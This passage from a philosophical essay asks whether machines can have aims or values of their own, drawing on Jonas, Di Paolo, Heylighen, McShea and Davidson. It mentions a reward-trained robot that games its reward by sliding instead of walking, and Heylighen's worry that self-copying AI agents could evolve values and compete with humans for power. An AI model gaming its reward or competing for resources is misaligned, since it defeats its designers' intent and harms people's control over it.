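His own explanation is that the marble's behaviour benefits nothing. If an animal had a marble and bowl in its head for balance, or if people used them to check whether a surface was steady, the marble's return to the bottom would contribute to a goal, though it would roll exactly as before. This supports premise 3 for ordinary machines. A thermostat is part of a goal-directed system because it keeps people warm, so the goal seems to depend on the people.

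But a goal need not benefit anything. Someone who spends twenty years on revenge may ruin his enemy, his family and himself, yet his life is clearly directed at a goal. The robot that learned to slide on its belly is no use to its engineers, and sliding probably doesn't benefit the robot either. A simpler way to exclude the marble is to require that the system detect how far it is from a state and use its own energy to get closer. Rosenblueth and colleagues already required something like this. A thermostat, a torpedo and a bacterium meet this condition, but the marble doesn't, nor does the pendulum with the magnet, because the magnet pulls without measuring anything. So machines can have aims in a sense that marbles cannot, whether or not anyone benefits.

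### Carrying out a purpose and having one

In his essay "Cybernetics and Purpose", the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that a feedback machine carries out a purpose without having one. In his view, a homing torpedo carries out the navy's purpose, much as a messenger might deliver a letter without knowing or caring what is in it. Jonas thought that having a purpose depends on metabolism, which a torpedo lacks.

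In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) finds a similar idea in several continental critics of cybernetics, who held that a goal must originate in the agent whose goal it is. He concludes that we cannot understand organisms on the model of machines, because an artefact's function is its contribution to some agent's goal, and so presupposes agents. This seems right about artefacts, but it does not rule out an artefact also being an agent, just as employees have their own goals even though being an employee presupposes an employer with goals.

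The dispute about thermostats is older than cybernetics. As Nahas recounts, the Harvard psychologist Edwin Holt imagined a swimming creature with a light-sensitive spot on one side and a fin on the other. Light on the spot makes the fin flap, so the creature swims in circles. A second spot and fin would let it steer towards the light, and a sense of heat would stop it from burning itself. Holt counted as purposive anything that behaves with respect to a specific feature of its environment, a definition that includes thermostats. The psychologist Howard Warren thought purpose also required anticipation. Ralph Barton Perry, who later held that any object of interest has value, thought it required learning. He granted that a thermostat's response offsets changes in the room, but denied that it occurs for the sake of offsetting them.

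A thermostat with a disconnected boiler can illustrate Perry's point. The thermostat will keep signalling for heat as long as the room is cold, even though the signal no longer warms the room. A cat that had learned to open a door by pushing it would eventually give up if the door were locked, and might try the window. The cat pushes the door because pushing has worked before, so the result helps to explain the behaviour.

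A robot that is still learning by reward resembles the cat in this respect, because it will gradually stop sliding if sliding stops earning reward. Jonas could answer that the robot is still carrying out the engineers' purpose, since they wrote the rule for the reward. But the engineers wanted it to walk, so it is hard to say whose purpose, if anyone's, it carries out when it slides.

### Where functions come from

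Several accounts of what gives a thing its function have different implications for the sliding robot. On the most familiar account, a maker or user assigns the function. Nguyen, in *A Functional Naturalism*, gives the example of a watch, whose function is to tell the time because watchmakers intend it to. If hearts have functions, this account can't explain every function, because a heart is for pumping blood even if nobody intended it to be.

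Another account explains function by past selection. *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* (Ayala, 1970) holds that natural selection, though itself a mechanistic process, accounts for the end-directed structures in organisms. On this view, the heart's function is to pump blood because we have hearts as a result of pumping having helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that is not their function because it is not why we have them.

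The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed a third account, in which a part's function is what it contributes to something the whole system can do. This account requires neither a maker nor a history, but it makes a part's function depend on what we want to explain. The heart's pumping contributes to blood circulation, while its thumping contributes to a doctor's ability to diagnose a faulty valve.

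| Source of the function | Thermostat | Heart | Network that controls the sliding robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maker or user assigns it | Keeping the room warm | None, unless somebody made it | Making the robot walk |
| Past selection explains it | Keeping the room warm, if manufacturers kept designs that did so | Pumping blood | Producing movements that earned reward, in this case sliding |
| It is a role in a larger system | Switching the boiler on and off | Pumping, if we are explaining circulation | Moving the legs and body, if we are explaining how the robot gets about |

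Training kept the connections that made the robot slide because sliding earned reward, so on the selection account those connections have a function that the engineers did not intend. One could object that natural selection works on a population whose members reproduce, while training adjusts a single network. But if an unthinking process can give the heart a function by keeping what works, it is not clear why the process has to involve reproduction.

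Some philosophers deny that anything in nature has a function. *Normativity without Artifice* (Bauer 2007) discusses Paul Sheldon Davies, who held that intentions fix the functions of artefacts and nothing fixes the functions of natural systems. It also quotes William James, who thought that nothing a body does is useful or harmful unless some intelligence treats its survival as an end. If they are right, a thermostat has a function and a heart only seems to. A machine's function would then come from outside it only because all functions come from minds, which is no evidence about whether a machine could have aims of its own. James also allowed that the intelligence might be the animal's own. A thermostat has no such intelligence, but this is a limit on what it can do and doesn't follow from its having been made.

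Nguyen argues that something people made can have a function that they did not give it. Biologists are trying to build simple living cells from non-living molecules, and Nguyen imagines that they succeed. One part of the new cell takes in resources and uses them for growth and repair, as its makers intended. The cell has no ancestors, so natural selection did not produce it. Nguyen then imagines that Alice, an expert at making such cells, hits her head and comes to believe that this part stores information. She builds an exact copy of the cell. Nguyen thinks that the part still has the function of running the cell's metabolism, because the cell would die without it, even though Alice intended it to store information. We can learn little about ordinary machines from this example, however, because a thermostat does not keep itself in existence by controlling the heating.

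### A vending machine in Panama

Daniel Dennett's best-known example about function is a drinks machine he called the two-bitser. Its American makers designed it to accept quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain internal state, and it releases a drink. If a metal disc of the right size and weight has the same effect, the machine has made a mistake. Suppose its owner then ships it to Panama, where a local coin, the quarter-balboa, also puts it into this state. If the owner wants it to accept quarter-balboas, it is working properly when it does so, and it makes a mistake when it accepts an American quarter. The function of the state has changed even though the machine's internal mechanism is the same.

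The machine's function depends entirely on what people want from it, but Dennett argued that natural selection fixes our own functions just as externally. If so, that dependence gives premise 3 less support. Our liking for sugar, for example, presumably evolved because it led our ancestors to ripe fruit, and now it leads us to sweets. To tell whether the liking was doing what it evolved to do, someone examining a brain would also need to know about our ancestors and what they ate.

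Natural selection is not a person and has no purposes, so we cannot serve its purposes as the drinks machine serves its owner's. This objection is correct, but it concerns who benefits from a function, not where the function comes from. My heart's function came from a process I had no part in, yet I benefit from it. But evolved functions do not always benefit the organism that has them. A honeybee that stings a bear to defend the hive usually dies, because its barbed sting stays in the bear's skin.

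A more promising argument is that people can act against their evolved functions. Couples who use contraception want sex without pregnancy, and nobody thinks their real aim must be to have children. The drinks machine cannot decide to stop selling drinks. This difference is real, but it concerns what people and the machine can do now, not where their functions came from.

### What is fixed when a machine learns

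A general-purpose computer makes it difficult to say what a fixed function is. Its manufacturer gave it the function of running whatever programs people load, and it cannot revise that. But users can change what it does whenever they want, having it calculate wages in the morning and play chess in the afternoon. As with a language model, the general function is fixed but gives very little indication of what the machine will be doing at any given time.

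Training separates a machine's function from its aims even further. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, defend a current version of premise 3. They argue that AI systems only appear to pursue goals, because they work within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". But they think even a bacterium has basic agency, because it continually adjusts to its surroundings to survive.

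This treats the objective that engineers use in training as if it were the same as the aims the trained system ends up with. Engineers programmed the robot's reward but did not program it to slide. The bacterium is also an awkward contrast to machines with fixed objectives, because it did not choose to pursue survival and cannot revise that goal. Formosa and colleagues could reply that the bacterium's goal, unlike the robot's, is to keep itself going. But that argument is about self-maintenance, and it would apply even to a robot that could revise its objectives.

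Formosa and colleagues also compare current AI systems to people who grew up under strong oppressive socialisation, because training imposes "values" that the systems cannot critically revise. The comparison may be fair, but it doesn't show that machines cannot value anything. A woman whose upbringing has taught her that her only worth lies in making her husband comfortable, and who has never been able to question this, may lack autonomy. But she does value his comfort, and that is a large part of what troubles us about her situation. So even if a machine cannot question the aims that training imposes on it, showing that it doesn't value them would take a further argument.

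### Degrees of agency

We can ask to what degree and in what respects a machine is an agent, rather than whether it is one. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* proposes five dimensions of agency: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. A system can score highly on one and poorly on another.

A system is at least minimally goal-directed if attributing goals to it helps us understand or predict its behaviour. Dung thinks this is true of bacteria and chess programs but not of pocket calculators, which do not seek out or maintain any state. A higher level requires goal-directed control, in which the system represents what its actions will lead to and how good the results would be. Under habitual control, by contrast, it learns only which actions tend to have good results. For example, one delivery robot might have learned that turning left in the lobby is worth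 10. Another might represent that the post room is on the left and that delivering a parcel there is worth 10. If the post room closes and both robots receive this information, the second can change its route at once. The first will keep turning left until enough wasted trips have lowered its estimate of what that turn is worth.

Autonomy is the dimension most relevant to premise 3. A system is minimally autonomous if it can start acting without someone else's prompting. Dung gives ChatGPT as an example of a system that cannot, since it waits for a prompt. A highly autonomous system also relies more on learning and less on built-in knowledge, because built-in dispositions leave the designer largely in control. It must be able to develop goals that its designer did not intentionally give it, as cats develop new preferences during their lives.

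The sliding robot seems to have developed at least one such goal. But an aim is not automatically the robot's own just because nobody intended it. If a faulty chip made the robot spin in circles, that would not make spinning its own aim. An intended aim also doesn't necessarily belong to the person who intended it. Parents may deliberately bring up a daughter to love music, and if they succeed, the love of music is hers. Dung's measure is useful for assessing how much control a designer has over a system, but not for determining whose aims the system has.

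Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. On Dung's account, a language model that only writes text has little or no efficacy, because a person has to act on what it writes. It has more if its developers let it run programs and send messages without approval. Efficacy affects how much a machine can do to achieve its aims, but not where those aims came from.

Dung bases his account of planning on that of the philosopher Patrick Butlin. To plan, a system must have learned to respond to instrumental value, which is the value something has because of what it leads to. Butlin argues that systems trained by reward can do this, because their training favours the greatest total reward rather than the greatest immediate one. Suppose a robot can stay where it is for a reward of 1, or open a gate for no reward and collect 10 at the next step. If a reward loses a tenth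 of its value with each step of delay, opening the gate is worth 9, so the robot should learn to open it. The robot then opens the gate because of what opening it leads to, and this is close to what Perry found missing in the thermostat.

Butlin also claims that some of these systems act for reasons. They represent what each action would lead to and how good the result would be, and use this information to choose. In his view, they therefore act on facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals. Dung replies that this merely renames goal-directed control. He proposes that a system acts for reasons in the full sense if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, and endorse or revise them as a result.

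A defender of premise 3 would do better to test whether a system can reflect on its aims than to ask where they came from, because a system that could examine and endorse an aim would have some claim to it whatever its origin. But the ability to reflect can't be required for having any aims of one's own, because that requirement, like Watson's account of valuing, would exclude small children. Dung leaves open whether a system could come to own its reasons in less sophisticated ways.

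Butlin's argument can show that the robot has a reason to open the gate, given its goal of collecting reward, but not that it has a reason to have that goal. People also run out of reasons at some point. A man taking an aspirin can explain that he has a headache, but he may not be able to say why he doesn't want one. The difference between him and the robot seems to be that a headache is bad for him, whether or not he can explain why.

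### Whether a machine has a good of its own

Perhaps nothing can be good or bad for a machine. Bedau argues that water is good for a plant because it promotes the plant's own interests, such as surviving and flourishing, which do not depend on whether anyone else values the plant. The plant does not need to want the water. The vortex in a draining bath will disappear without a continual supply of water, but Bedau holds that the water is not good for the vortex, because a vortex has no interests. He acknowledges that explaining this difference would take a theory of value. Without one, it is unclear whether a machine is more like the plant or the vortex.

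We say that oil is good for an engine and that damp is bad for a thermostat. John Basl has argued that machines without consciousness may have interests in something like this sense, though not interests we need to care about. The best reason for this view is the comparison with plants. If a plant has an interest in water because natural selection organised its parts towards survival and reproduction, a machine whose designers organised its parts towards some end seems to have an interest in whatever serves that end. Someone who accepts the plant's interests but rejects the machine's has to explain why it matters that the plant evolved. But one could also conclude that being organised towards an end is not enough to give even the plant interests that matter morally.

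Basing a machine's good on its function is a problem because a machine can function well without benefiting. If it is good for the two-bitser to do its job, then accepting American quarters becomes bad for it when its owner moves it to Panama. It would be strange if something's own good could change because of its owner's business plans. Basl's supporters could avoid this by appealing to what the original designers intended, but that would not help with the torpedo, which functions perfectly when it blows itself up. If functioning well is good for a torpedo, then so is being destroyed. It is more natural to say that the explosion is good for the navy. Nguyen argues more generally that biological functions benefit their possessors, while the functions of artefacts need not. The honeybee seems to be an exception to the claim about biological functions.

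Christine Korsgaard distinguishes between functioning well and having a good that matters to the creature itself. A sharp knife cuts better, but this matters only to the cook. A dog functions better when it has eaten, and this matters to the dog, who feels hungry and looks for food. The distinction depends on whether a thing's own condition matters to it, not on whether a designer or natural selection gave it its function, so it offers little support to premise 3. A machine's condition might not matter to the machine, however its aims arose.

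The agent with set points for food and water is a difficult case. It registers how far it is from each set point and acts to get closer, so its condition guides what it does, as the dog's hunger does. This is not enough if mattering requires feeling, which is the same disagreement as whether valuing requires feeling. The agent also differs from the dog, which will die if it doesn't eat. The agent's food level is a number that the designer chose to call "food", and nothing has to happen to the agent if it falls to zero. An engineer could even build a robot that treats rust as food, and it would damage itself by staying in water until its joints seized.

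## Whether only living, evolved things can have values

People who accept premise 4, that only evolved, self-maintaining organisms have aims of their own, think the most important difference between living things and machines is that living things die if their needs go unmet.

### What metabolism puts at stake

Hans Jonas developed the idea in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), where he compared organisms with engines. Petrol flows through an engine, but the engine's parts stay the same, and the engine is still there when the petrol runs out. An animal rebuilds its tissues out of its food, so it can outlast any particular matter in its body, but it always needs more and dies if it cannot get it. Jonas thought that such a being is concerned with its own existence, and that nothing mattered to anything before there were beings like this.

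The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined a self-maintaining system more technically, as a network of processes whose products keep regenerating the network and separate it from its surroundings (Tomczyk, 2024, *I Act Therefore I Live?*). In a cell, for example, proteins help to build the membrane, and the membrane stops the proteins from drifting away. Later writers added that such a network is precarious, meaning that each process would stop or run down without the others. If the membrane bursts, the molecules that were repairing it disperse. A brick wall is not precarious in this sense, because each brick would remain a brick without the rest.

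The French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem separated organisms from machines for other reasons. In "Machine and Organism", a lecture from the 1940s, he observed that a machine part usually has one function, while an organ can have several or take over another organ's. He described an experiment in which a biologist moved a placenta from a rabbit's womb into its abdominal cavity. The placenta attached to the intestine and developed to term, so the intestine served as a womb. Canguilhem also held that organisms set their own norms, whereas a machine works well or badly only by its user's standards. For example, when someone moves to the high mountains, her body makes more red blood cells. Her new count is healthy at that altitude, though it might suggest illness at sea level.

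His point about organs no longer clearly separates organisms from machines. In 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues described a six-legged robot that could find a new way of walking within about two minutes of damage to a leg, with the other legs taking over some of the damaged leg's work. But the engineers had decided that a good gait was a fast one, so the robot found a new method without setting a new norm. Jonas's theory suggests that the mountain dweller's norm comes from her body's need to carry enough oxygen to keep her alive.

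### When things can go better or worse

Candle flames are a problem for Jonas. The matter in a flame constantly changes, and the flame keeps itself going by melting and vaporising the wax it burns. It goes out without wax or air, but nobody thinks it is concerned with its own existence. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2022) raises a similar objection to theories that derive purpose from self-production. In autocatalysis, the product of a chemical reaction speeds up that reaction. The process is not alive, yet it meets these theories' conditions for having purposes.

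The best-known answer comes from the enactivist Ezequiel Di Paolo. *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005) argues that self-production is not enough for anything to be better or worse for a system, because it is all or nothing. The system must also be adaptive, meaning that it can detect, at least in some circumstances, whether it is approaching the limits of what it can survive, and can act to move away from them.

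Suppose a cell survives as long as the salt level inside it stays between 1 and 9. It is equally alive at 5 and at 8, and if it behaves the same way at both levels, self-production alone gives it no reason to prefer 5. Now suppose the cell starts pumping out salt whenever the level passes 7. It then treats 8 as worse than 5, and Di Paolo thinks this is where its own point of view begins. A candle flame has no point of view, because it burns the same way until the wax is gone.

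This seems to make harm depend too much on detection. Carbon monoxide has no smell, and a sleeping family may not react to it at all, but it is still bad for them. Di Paolo's requirement is more plausible as an account of what a system treats as bad than of what is bad for it. Only treating something as bad is close to valuing, so he is probably right to require some response from the system. But his requirement also makes it less obvious that the system has to be alive, because a machine can detect that it is approaching a limit.

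Tomczyk goes further. She adopts three conditions for being an agent from Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde. An agent must be a distinct individual, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by norms. Being alive is not one of the conditions. She argues that a group of people, or a person combined with a device, can meet all three, although neither is alive as a whole. In these cases the living members enable the whole to meet the conditions. But she expects that if anyone ever builds an autonomous system from scratch, it will function just like an organism without being biologically alive.

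### Heylighen's layers of selectors

Natural selection is central to Francis Heylighen's account of values, which he defines as systematic preferences, or criteria for judging some options better than others. He begins with the flow of energy and matter that every organism needs. A river also depends on a flow, but gravity drives it, and the river does nothing to replenish itself in a drought. An animal will travel a long way to find water, and a plant will send its roots deeper. Heylighen attributes this difference to natural selection, which he says turned an outside force into an internal drive to survive, grow and reproduce. On his account, whatever helps an organism do these things is good for it, and whatever threatens them is bad.

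Organisms that could not detect danger before it killed them would not last long, so organisms evolved what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that reject a bad action before natural selection eliminates the organism. The first was the cell membrane, which lets in food and keeps out poisons. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might have killed it. Pain makes it pull away from a thorn, and an animal with some foresight can see a thorn bush, imagine the pain and walk round it. Each new layer of selectors tends to be more abstract than the last and to anticipate events further ahead.

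These selectors make mistakes, as when a poisonous fruit tastes sweet, but natural selection eliminates organisms that make them systematically. Heylighen insists that evolution never combined the selectors into a single utility function. They respond to different things over different lengths of time, and circumstances determine which one prevails. A hungry deer may eat in a clearing until a twig cracks and fear makes it run. In humans, conscious thought involves something like a discussion between the selectors, and we can choose goals beyond our present situation, an ability Heylighen calls autotely.

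Heylighen thinks that AI systems have none of this on their own. They do not make their own parts, and they stop if the electricity fails, without trying to restore it. Users give them their goals, and they can at most set subordinate goals for themselves. Training gives them what he calls acquired preferences, which can imitate human value judgments very closely, but it does not give them a drive of their own that events could help or hinder. He concludes that nothing feels good or bad to them and that we need not worry about their suffering for now. He also sees no reason for them to want power, because developers and customers select them for being useful, whereas natural selection made animals compete.

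The jobs we give AI systems may be the only reason they do not look after their own power supply. A language model in charge of its data centre's equipment might well try to restore the electricity after an outage. Heylighen could reply that it would do so because somebody had given it that job.

Heylighen's other main argument is that nobody could compute a complete utility function. He calculates that a 500-word answer using a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10<sup>2000</sup> possible versions, far too many for any computer to score. Chess has about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences of moves, if each of 60 turns offers 30 options. He infers that a paperclip machine could never work out how to remove every obstacle to its goal, and that an intelligent system needs a rich set of values to judge what is relevant.

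But these numbers count the options a system would have to search, and scoring any one of them may still be easy. For example, the rule "one point per paperclip" gives every outcome a number. A chess program can't examine 10<sup>88</sup> sequences, but it can detect checkmate, and the best programs beat every human player after examining a tiny fraction of the possibilities. So the calculation shows that no machine could be guaranteed to find the best plan, but a machine with one simple goal could find very good ones.

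Heylighen is more convincing when he argues that people could not write down their own values. Someone buying a coat might care about price, safety, beauty and twenty other things without knowing how much each matters or how they affect one another. This is a serious problem for programming human values into a machine, but it does not settle whether a machine could have values of its own.

The lack of a single utility function does not separate organisms from language models either. Heylighen describes training by reward as a form of vicarious selection and says that language models already have "a rudimentary analogue of distributed valuation". So the drive towards self-maintenance has to account for the whole difference between inherent values and acquired preferences. But people acquire many of their values too. A woman may love jazz because her father played it every Sunday, even though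 jazz does not help her body maintain itself. Heylighen could say that she learned to love it through pleasure and attachment, which evolution gave her. That is probably true, but we would still need a reason to think that values can only develop from evolved capacities like these.

### Values that cost survival

People go on hunger strike, take vows of celibacy and run into burning buildings, which may seem puzzling if values began as aids to survival and reproduction. The zoologist Andrzej Elżanowski (2024) offers part of an explanation in *On the Evolutionary Origin of Values*, which distinguishes biological values from subjective ones. Food has biological value for a bacterium because it helps the bacterium reproduce, but nothing in the bacterium values it. He thinks this is true of most organisms, including most invertebrates, and that only an observer like us can recognise the values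 in their lives.

Subjective values came later, mainly in vertebrates, when natural selection turned biological values into experiences such as pain from injury and thirst from dehydration. Animals that could choose between several ways of avoiding pain did better than animals with fixed reflexes, so natural selection favoured greater intelligence and larger brains. But a pleasant experience is an end in itself for the animal that has it. Some adult mammals and birds play even when it does not help them reproduce, and people seek pleasure even when it means having fewer children or none. Those who can reflect on their lives may also adopt goals that interfere with reproduction.

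Elżanowski criticises the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio for treating the body's internal balance as the final goal from which values come. Natural selection sets that balance to promote reproduction, and the body will disrupt the balance if doing so produces more offspring. Pacific salmon, for instance, stop eating on their way upriver, spawn and die.

Natural selection gives us substitutes for reproductive success, such as affection for the children we live with, and these can lead us to do things that don't help us reproduce. A man who runs into a fire to save his adopted daughter risks his life for a child who carries none of his genes. He isn't mistaken about what he values. Evolution may explain why he can love a child at all, but he values his daughter, and he would not value her any more if saving her also helped his genes.

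This is awkward for premise 4. If a value no longer has to serve survival once an organism has it, survival seems to explain only how organisms came to have values, and a machine might come to have them in some other way. Elżanowski says that the brain is the only known source of subjective values, but he admits that nobody understands how physical events in a brain come to feel good or bad. Until someone does, it will be hard to show that the same thing could never happen in a machine.

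### A structure instead of a history

Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, proposes a requirement that doesn't mention life or evolution. In *Machine wanting* (2013), he argues that wants, preferences and cares are physical things or events, so no chain of pure logic can end in one. You can reason from "the kettle is on" and "kettles boil" to "the kettle will boil", but no number of such steps will make you want tea. He infers that a pure-logic machine will never want anything. In a later talk, *The hierarchical organization of goal directedness in thought and action* (2016), he holds that wants and cares are more like emotions than like reasoning, and that all deliberate thought depends on them.

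McShea thinks that every goal-directed system consists of a small thing moving inside a larger field that directs it. The small thing has some independence, so it can stray and return. *Field goals*, a conference abstract on the same theory, gives as examples a sunflower turning in the field of the sun's rays and a self-driving car guided by satellite signals. Human wanting probably has this structure too, with whatever produces our behaviour inside a neural field.

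One could object that a running computer is also a physical thing, and that a printed program has no wants for the same reason that a printed diagram of a brain has none. McShea partly anticipates this objection by allowing that the containing field could in principle be virtual, so an ordinary computer might simulate behaviour driven by wants. He suspects, however, that physical containment works better and may need new hardware.

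The theory also has to explain why the satellites direct the car but my thirst seems to be mine. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) distinguish being directed at a goal from directing oneself. They argue that how much of an agent something is depends on how many fields it has inside it and how deeply they are nested. Most of the car's direction comes from outside it, while much of a thirsty person's comes from within her. On this view, a machine could become more of an agent by degrees without ever having been alive.

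### A duplicate without a past

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks home and greets his friends, and nobody notices the difference. It has no ancestors and has never learned anything.

Some philosophers hold that such a copy would have no ordinary mental life. Ruth Millikan, who explains the functions of organs and mental states by past selection, said in 1984 that an accidental double of her would have no beliefs, hopes or fears, because it would have the wrong evolutionary history. Davidson also denied that his copy had thoughts, but his reasons were that it could not recognise friends it had never met and had not learned its words from dealing with the things they refer to. Because his objection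 is about an individual's own past, it applies to a newly formed copy but not to a machine that has spent years learning, even if that machine did not evolve.

Suppose the copy is of a woman whose brother is in hospital. She drives there too fast, feels sick in the lift, and cries with relief when the doctor says he will recover. She is wrong to think that she grew up with him, but it is very hard to believe that nothing matters to her, or that breaking a promise to her would let no one down. On almost any account of valuing based on what a person now wants, judges or feels, she values her brother's recovery. Millikan's view would be easier to accept if it denied only that the copy's heart has the function of pumping blood. But it also implies that the copy has no fears, and it seems more reasonable to give up the theory than to accept that.

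The case is useful, even though it is wildly improbable and our intuitions about it may not be worth much, because it separates an organism's history from its present condition, which are never separate in ordinary life. If the copy values something, then having values depends on a certain kind of organisation, which we got through evolution. A history of natural selection would still be good evidence that a creature has that organisation, just as a medical degree is evidence that someone can set a broken arm.

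Virenque and Mossio (2023), in *What is Agency?*, defend a theory of agency that explains an organism's purpose by how it maintains itself now. They treat the relationship between agency and evolution as one of the challenges for their theory.

A designer could also copy the results of evolution deliberately. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, propose that human values consist roughly of the values we share with other mammals, human intelligence, and several thousand years of culture. The mammalian part includes attachment, playfulness, anger and grief. They suggest building an AI system around a core of mammalian goals, which it would refine by studying human books, films and behaviour. Their aim is to give the machine a better starting point for learning what people want. But if having values depends on present organisation, a machine with enough of a mammal's organisation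 could not be excluded just because its attachments came from a laboratory. A list of mammalian goals would probably not be nearly enough, since a mammal's grief involves its whole body.

### Robots that must keep themselves running

David McFarland, an Oxford zoologist who studied animal decision-making, considered robots that would have to look after themselves. A self-sufficient robot repeats a cycle of working, finding fuel and refuelling, and must avoid running so low on energy that it cannot recover. Suppose its battery holds 100 units, its work uses 8 units an hour, and the journey to the charger takes 12. It can work for 11 hours and arrive with nothing to spare. If it works for one more hour, it will have only 4 units left, too few to reach the charger. A useful robot must therefore balance its owner's job against its own needs, as a bird balances feeding its chicks against feeding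 itself.

A robot like this has a need in a sense that an agent tracking a number called "food" does not. But an owner who finds it stranded can plug it in, and it will work as before. Relatedly, Heylighen says that a robot's body is mostly hard, inert material that is indifferent to the conditions around it and needs only electricity.

However, the ability to stop and restart cannot be the whole difference between the robot and a living thing. Tardigrades, tiny animals that live in moss and water, can dry out almost completely, show no detectable metabolism for years, and revive when they get wet. It would be odd to say that an active tardigrade has nothing at stake because it could have survived drying out. The robot also differs in that it does not continually rebuild its own parts.

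In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed narrowing this gap by building robots out of soft materials full of sensors, so that a tear or too much pressure would register throughout the body. The robot would have to keep its internal conditions within the narrow range it needed to keep working, and would evaluate everything it did by the effects on those conditions. Man and Damasio thought that such a machine might have something like feelings. Their proposal ties the set points to things that can damage the robot, whereas a designer can attach the numbers in Keramati and Gutkin's formula for hunger and thirst to anything.

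A machine doesn't have values just because it can be damaged and acts to prevent the damage. An engineer could wire a thermostat to a small explosive that goes off if the room falls below 10 degrees. The thermostat would then have to keep the room warm to go on existing, and it would respond as the temperature approached the limit. But it would work exactly as it did before, and it would be silly to say that it now cared about warmth. Jonas and Di Paolo could reply that the thermostat doesn't produce itself, so the danger has nothing to do with how it is made. This is fair, but it means that vulnerability isn't sufficient for valuing, and that a soft robot would be a clearer case only if its responses to damage were much richer than the thermostat's.

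Another possibility is that a thing can care only if its parts do too. *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, takes up an idea from Daniel Dennett's late work, which drew on the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. Dennett came to think that real minds need parts that have simpler kinds of caring and agency. A brain consists of living cells, each of which has to keep itself alive, while a computer consists of switches that have no "skin in the game". This would explain why the thermostat with the explosive doesn't care and why Man and Damasio's robot might not either. But cells are made of molecules, which don't care about anything, so at some level caring has to come from parts that don't care. Perhaps the lowest level of caring has to be a cell, but we would need some reason to think so, and the fact that every caring thing we know is made of cells is not a very strong one.

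### Machines that evolve

Having evolved is not sufficient for having values, at least if artificial selection counts as evolution. In 2006, NASA launched three small satellites with antennas that a computer program had designed by artificial selection. The program generated many shapes, kept the ones that performed best in simulation, varied them and repeated the process. Nobody planned the final shape, which came from variation and selection, but the antenna obviously values nothing.

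The antenna did not have to survive by its own efforts, because the program selected the best designs. In Tierra, a system that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, short computer programs copied themselves in a shared memory, with occasional errors. When the memory filled up, the system first deleted the oldest programs and those that made the most mistakes, but nobody scored them for usefulness. Ray began with a program of 80 instructions. Parasites of about 45 instructions soon appeared, which had lost the ability to copy themselves and used their neighbours' copying instructions instead.

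These programs evolved under something like natural selection, and each could lose its place in memory. Yet it seems implausible that a parasite of 45 instructions wants to survive. It doesn't detect danger or change course, so it fails both Di Paolo's test and Elżanowski's. The problem may be that the programs were so simple, rather than that they were artificial. Bacteria are far more complicated, and many people doubt that they value anything either.

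Heylighen explains inherent values by evolution and self-maintenance, but he does not accept that only organisms could have them. He takes seriously the possibility that more capable systems could develop values of their own. He warns that if developers let AI agents copy themselves with variation, selection will favour whichever agents spread best, whether or not they are useful to people. If those agents needed power to multiply, they might evolve their own values and compete with us for electricity. He also says he does not want to restrict experience to biological organisms, although he thinks we cannot yet build anything with an organism's autonomy and sensitivity.

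### Having evolved, being alive and having something to lose

Premise 4 combines several requirements that nearly always occur together in nature but can occur separately in artificial and imaginary cases. For example, Thetis, the sea goddess in the *Iliad*, cannot die but grieves because her son Achilles will.

| Case | Did it evolve? | Is it alive? | Must it act to stay in existence? | Does it value anything? |
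|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Accidental copy of a woman | No | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |
| NASA's antenna | Yes, artificially | No | No | No |
| Parasite in Tierra | Yes, artificially | Not on most definitions | No, though the system can delete it | Very doubtful |
| Thermostat with an explosive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Thetis | No | Yes, in the story | No | Yes, in the story |

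The first and third columns of the table match the last column poorly. Being alive matches it better, because everything in the table that clearly values something is alive. But we know of only a few kinds of valuers, and all are animals, so they also all have cells, contain carbon and live on one planet. Being alive may be what matters, or it may be some other feature that living animals have and other things so far lack, such as a body whose condition affects everything they attend to. The arguments from Jonas to Heylighen are mostly attempts to identify that feature. If any of them succeeds, a machine that had the feature without being alive would also have values.

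Having something to lose is the most attractive of the requirements, because it is hard to see how anything could matter to a being that could never be worse off. But Thetis, who can't starve or drown, still suffers a terrible loss when her son dies, which suggests that the loss need not be of one's own existence. Someone who agrees with Jonas might answer that Homer gave her a mortal mother's feelings, and that we can't imagine how a being that never needed anything would come to love anyone. That may be true, but it is a claim about how love develops, and the man who runs into the fire already shows that love can end up far removed from the needs it grew out of.

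The requirement, then, could mean two things. It could mean that a valuer must be able to perish. That is definite enough for an engineer to test, but Thetis counts against its being necessary, and the thermostat with the explosive shows that it isn't sufficient. Or it could mean that a valuer must be able to lose something it cares about. Nobody could disagree with that, but we would have to know what a machine cares about before we could use it to decide whether the machine values anything.

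## Values that designers build into machines

Many philosophers of technology think that artifacts can embody values because of how people designed them. A sea dyke, for example, has no wants and nothing to lose, so it doesn't value anything, but it would be strange to say that it has nothing to do with safety. Embodying values in this way is the weakest sense in which a machine can have them. Someone could accept it along with all four premises of the argument against machine values, because that argument is about valuing. Some philosophers deny that machines can have values even in this sense.

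### Pitt's defence of neutrality

According to the neutrality thesis, technology is neither good nor bad in itself, and only what people do with it can be. Pitt (2014) gives one of the main defences of this thesis in *“Guns Don't Kill, People Kill”*. He defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates them to act. By this definition, a bridge has no values because it has no preferences or motives.

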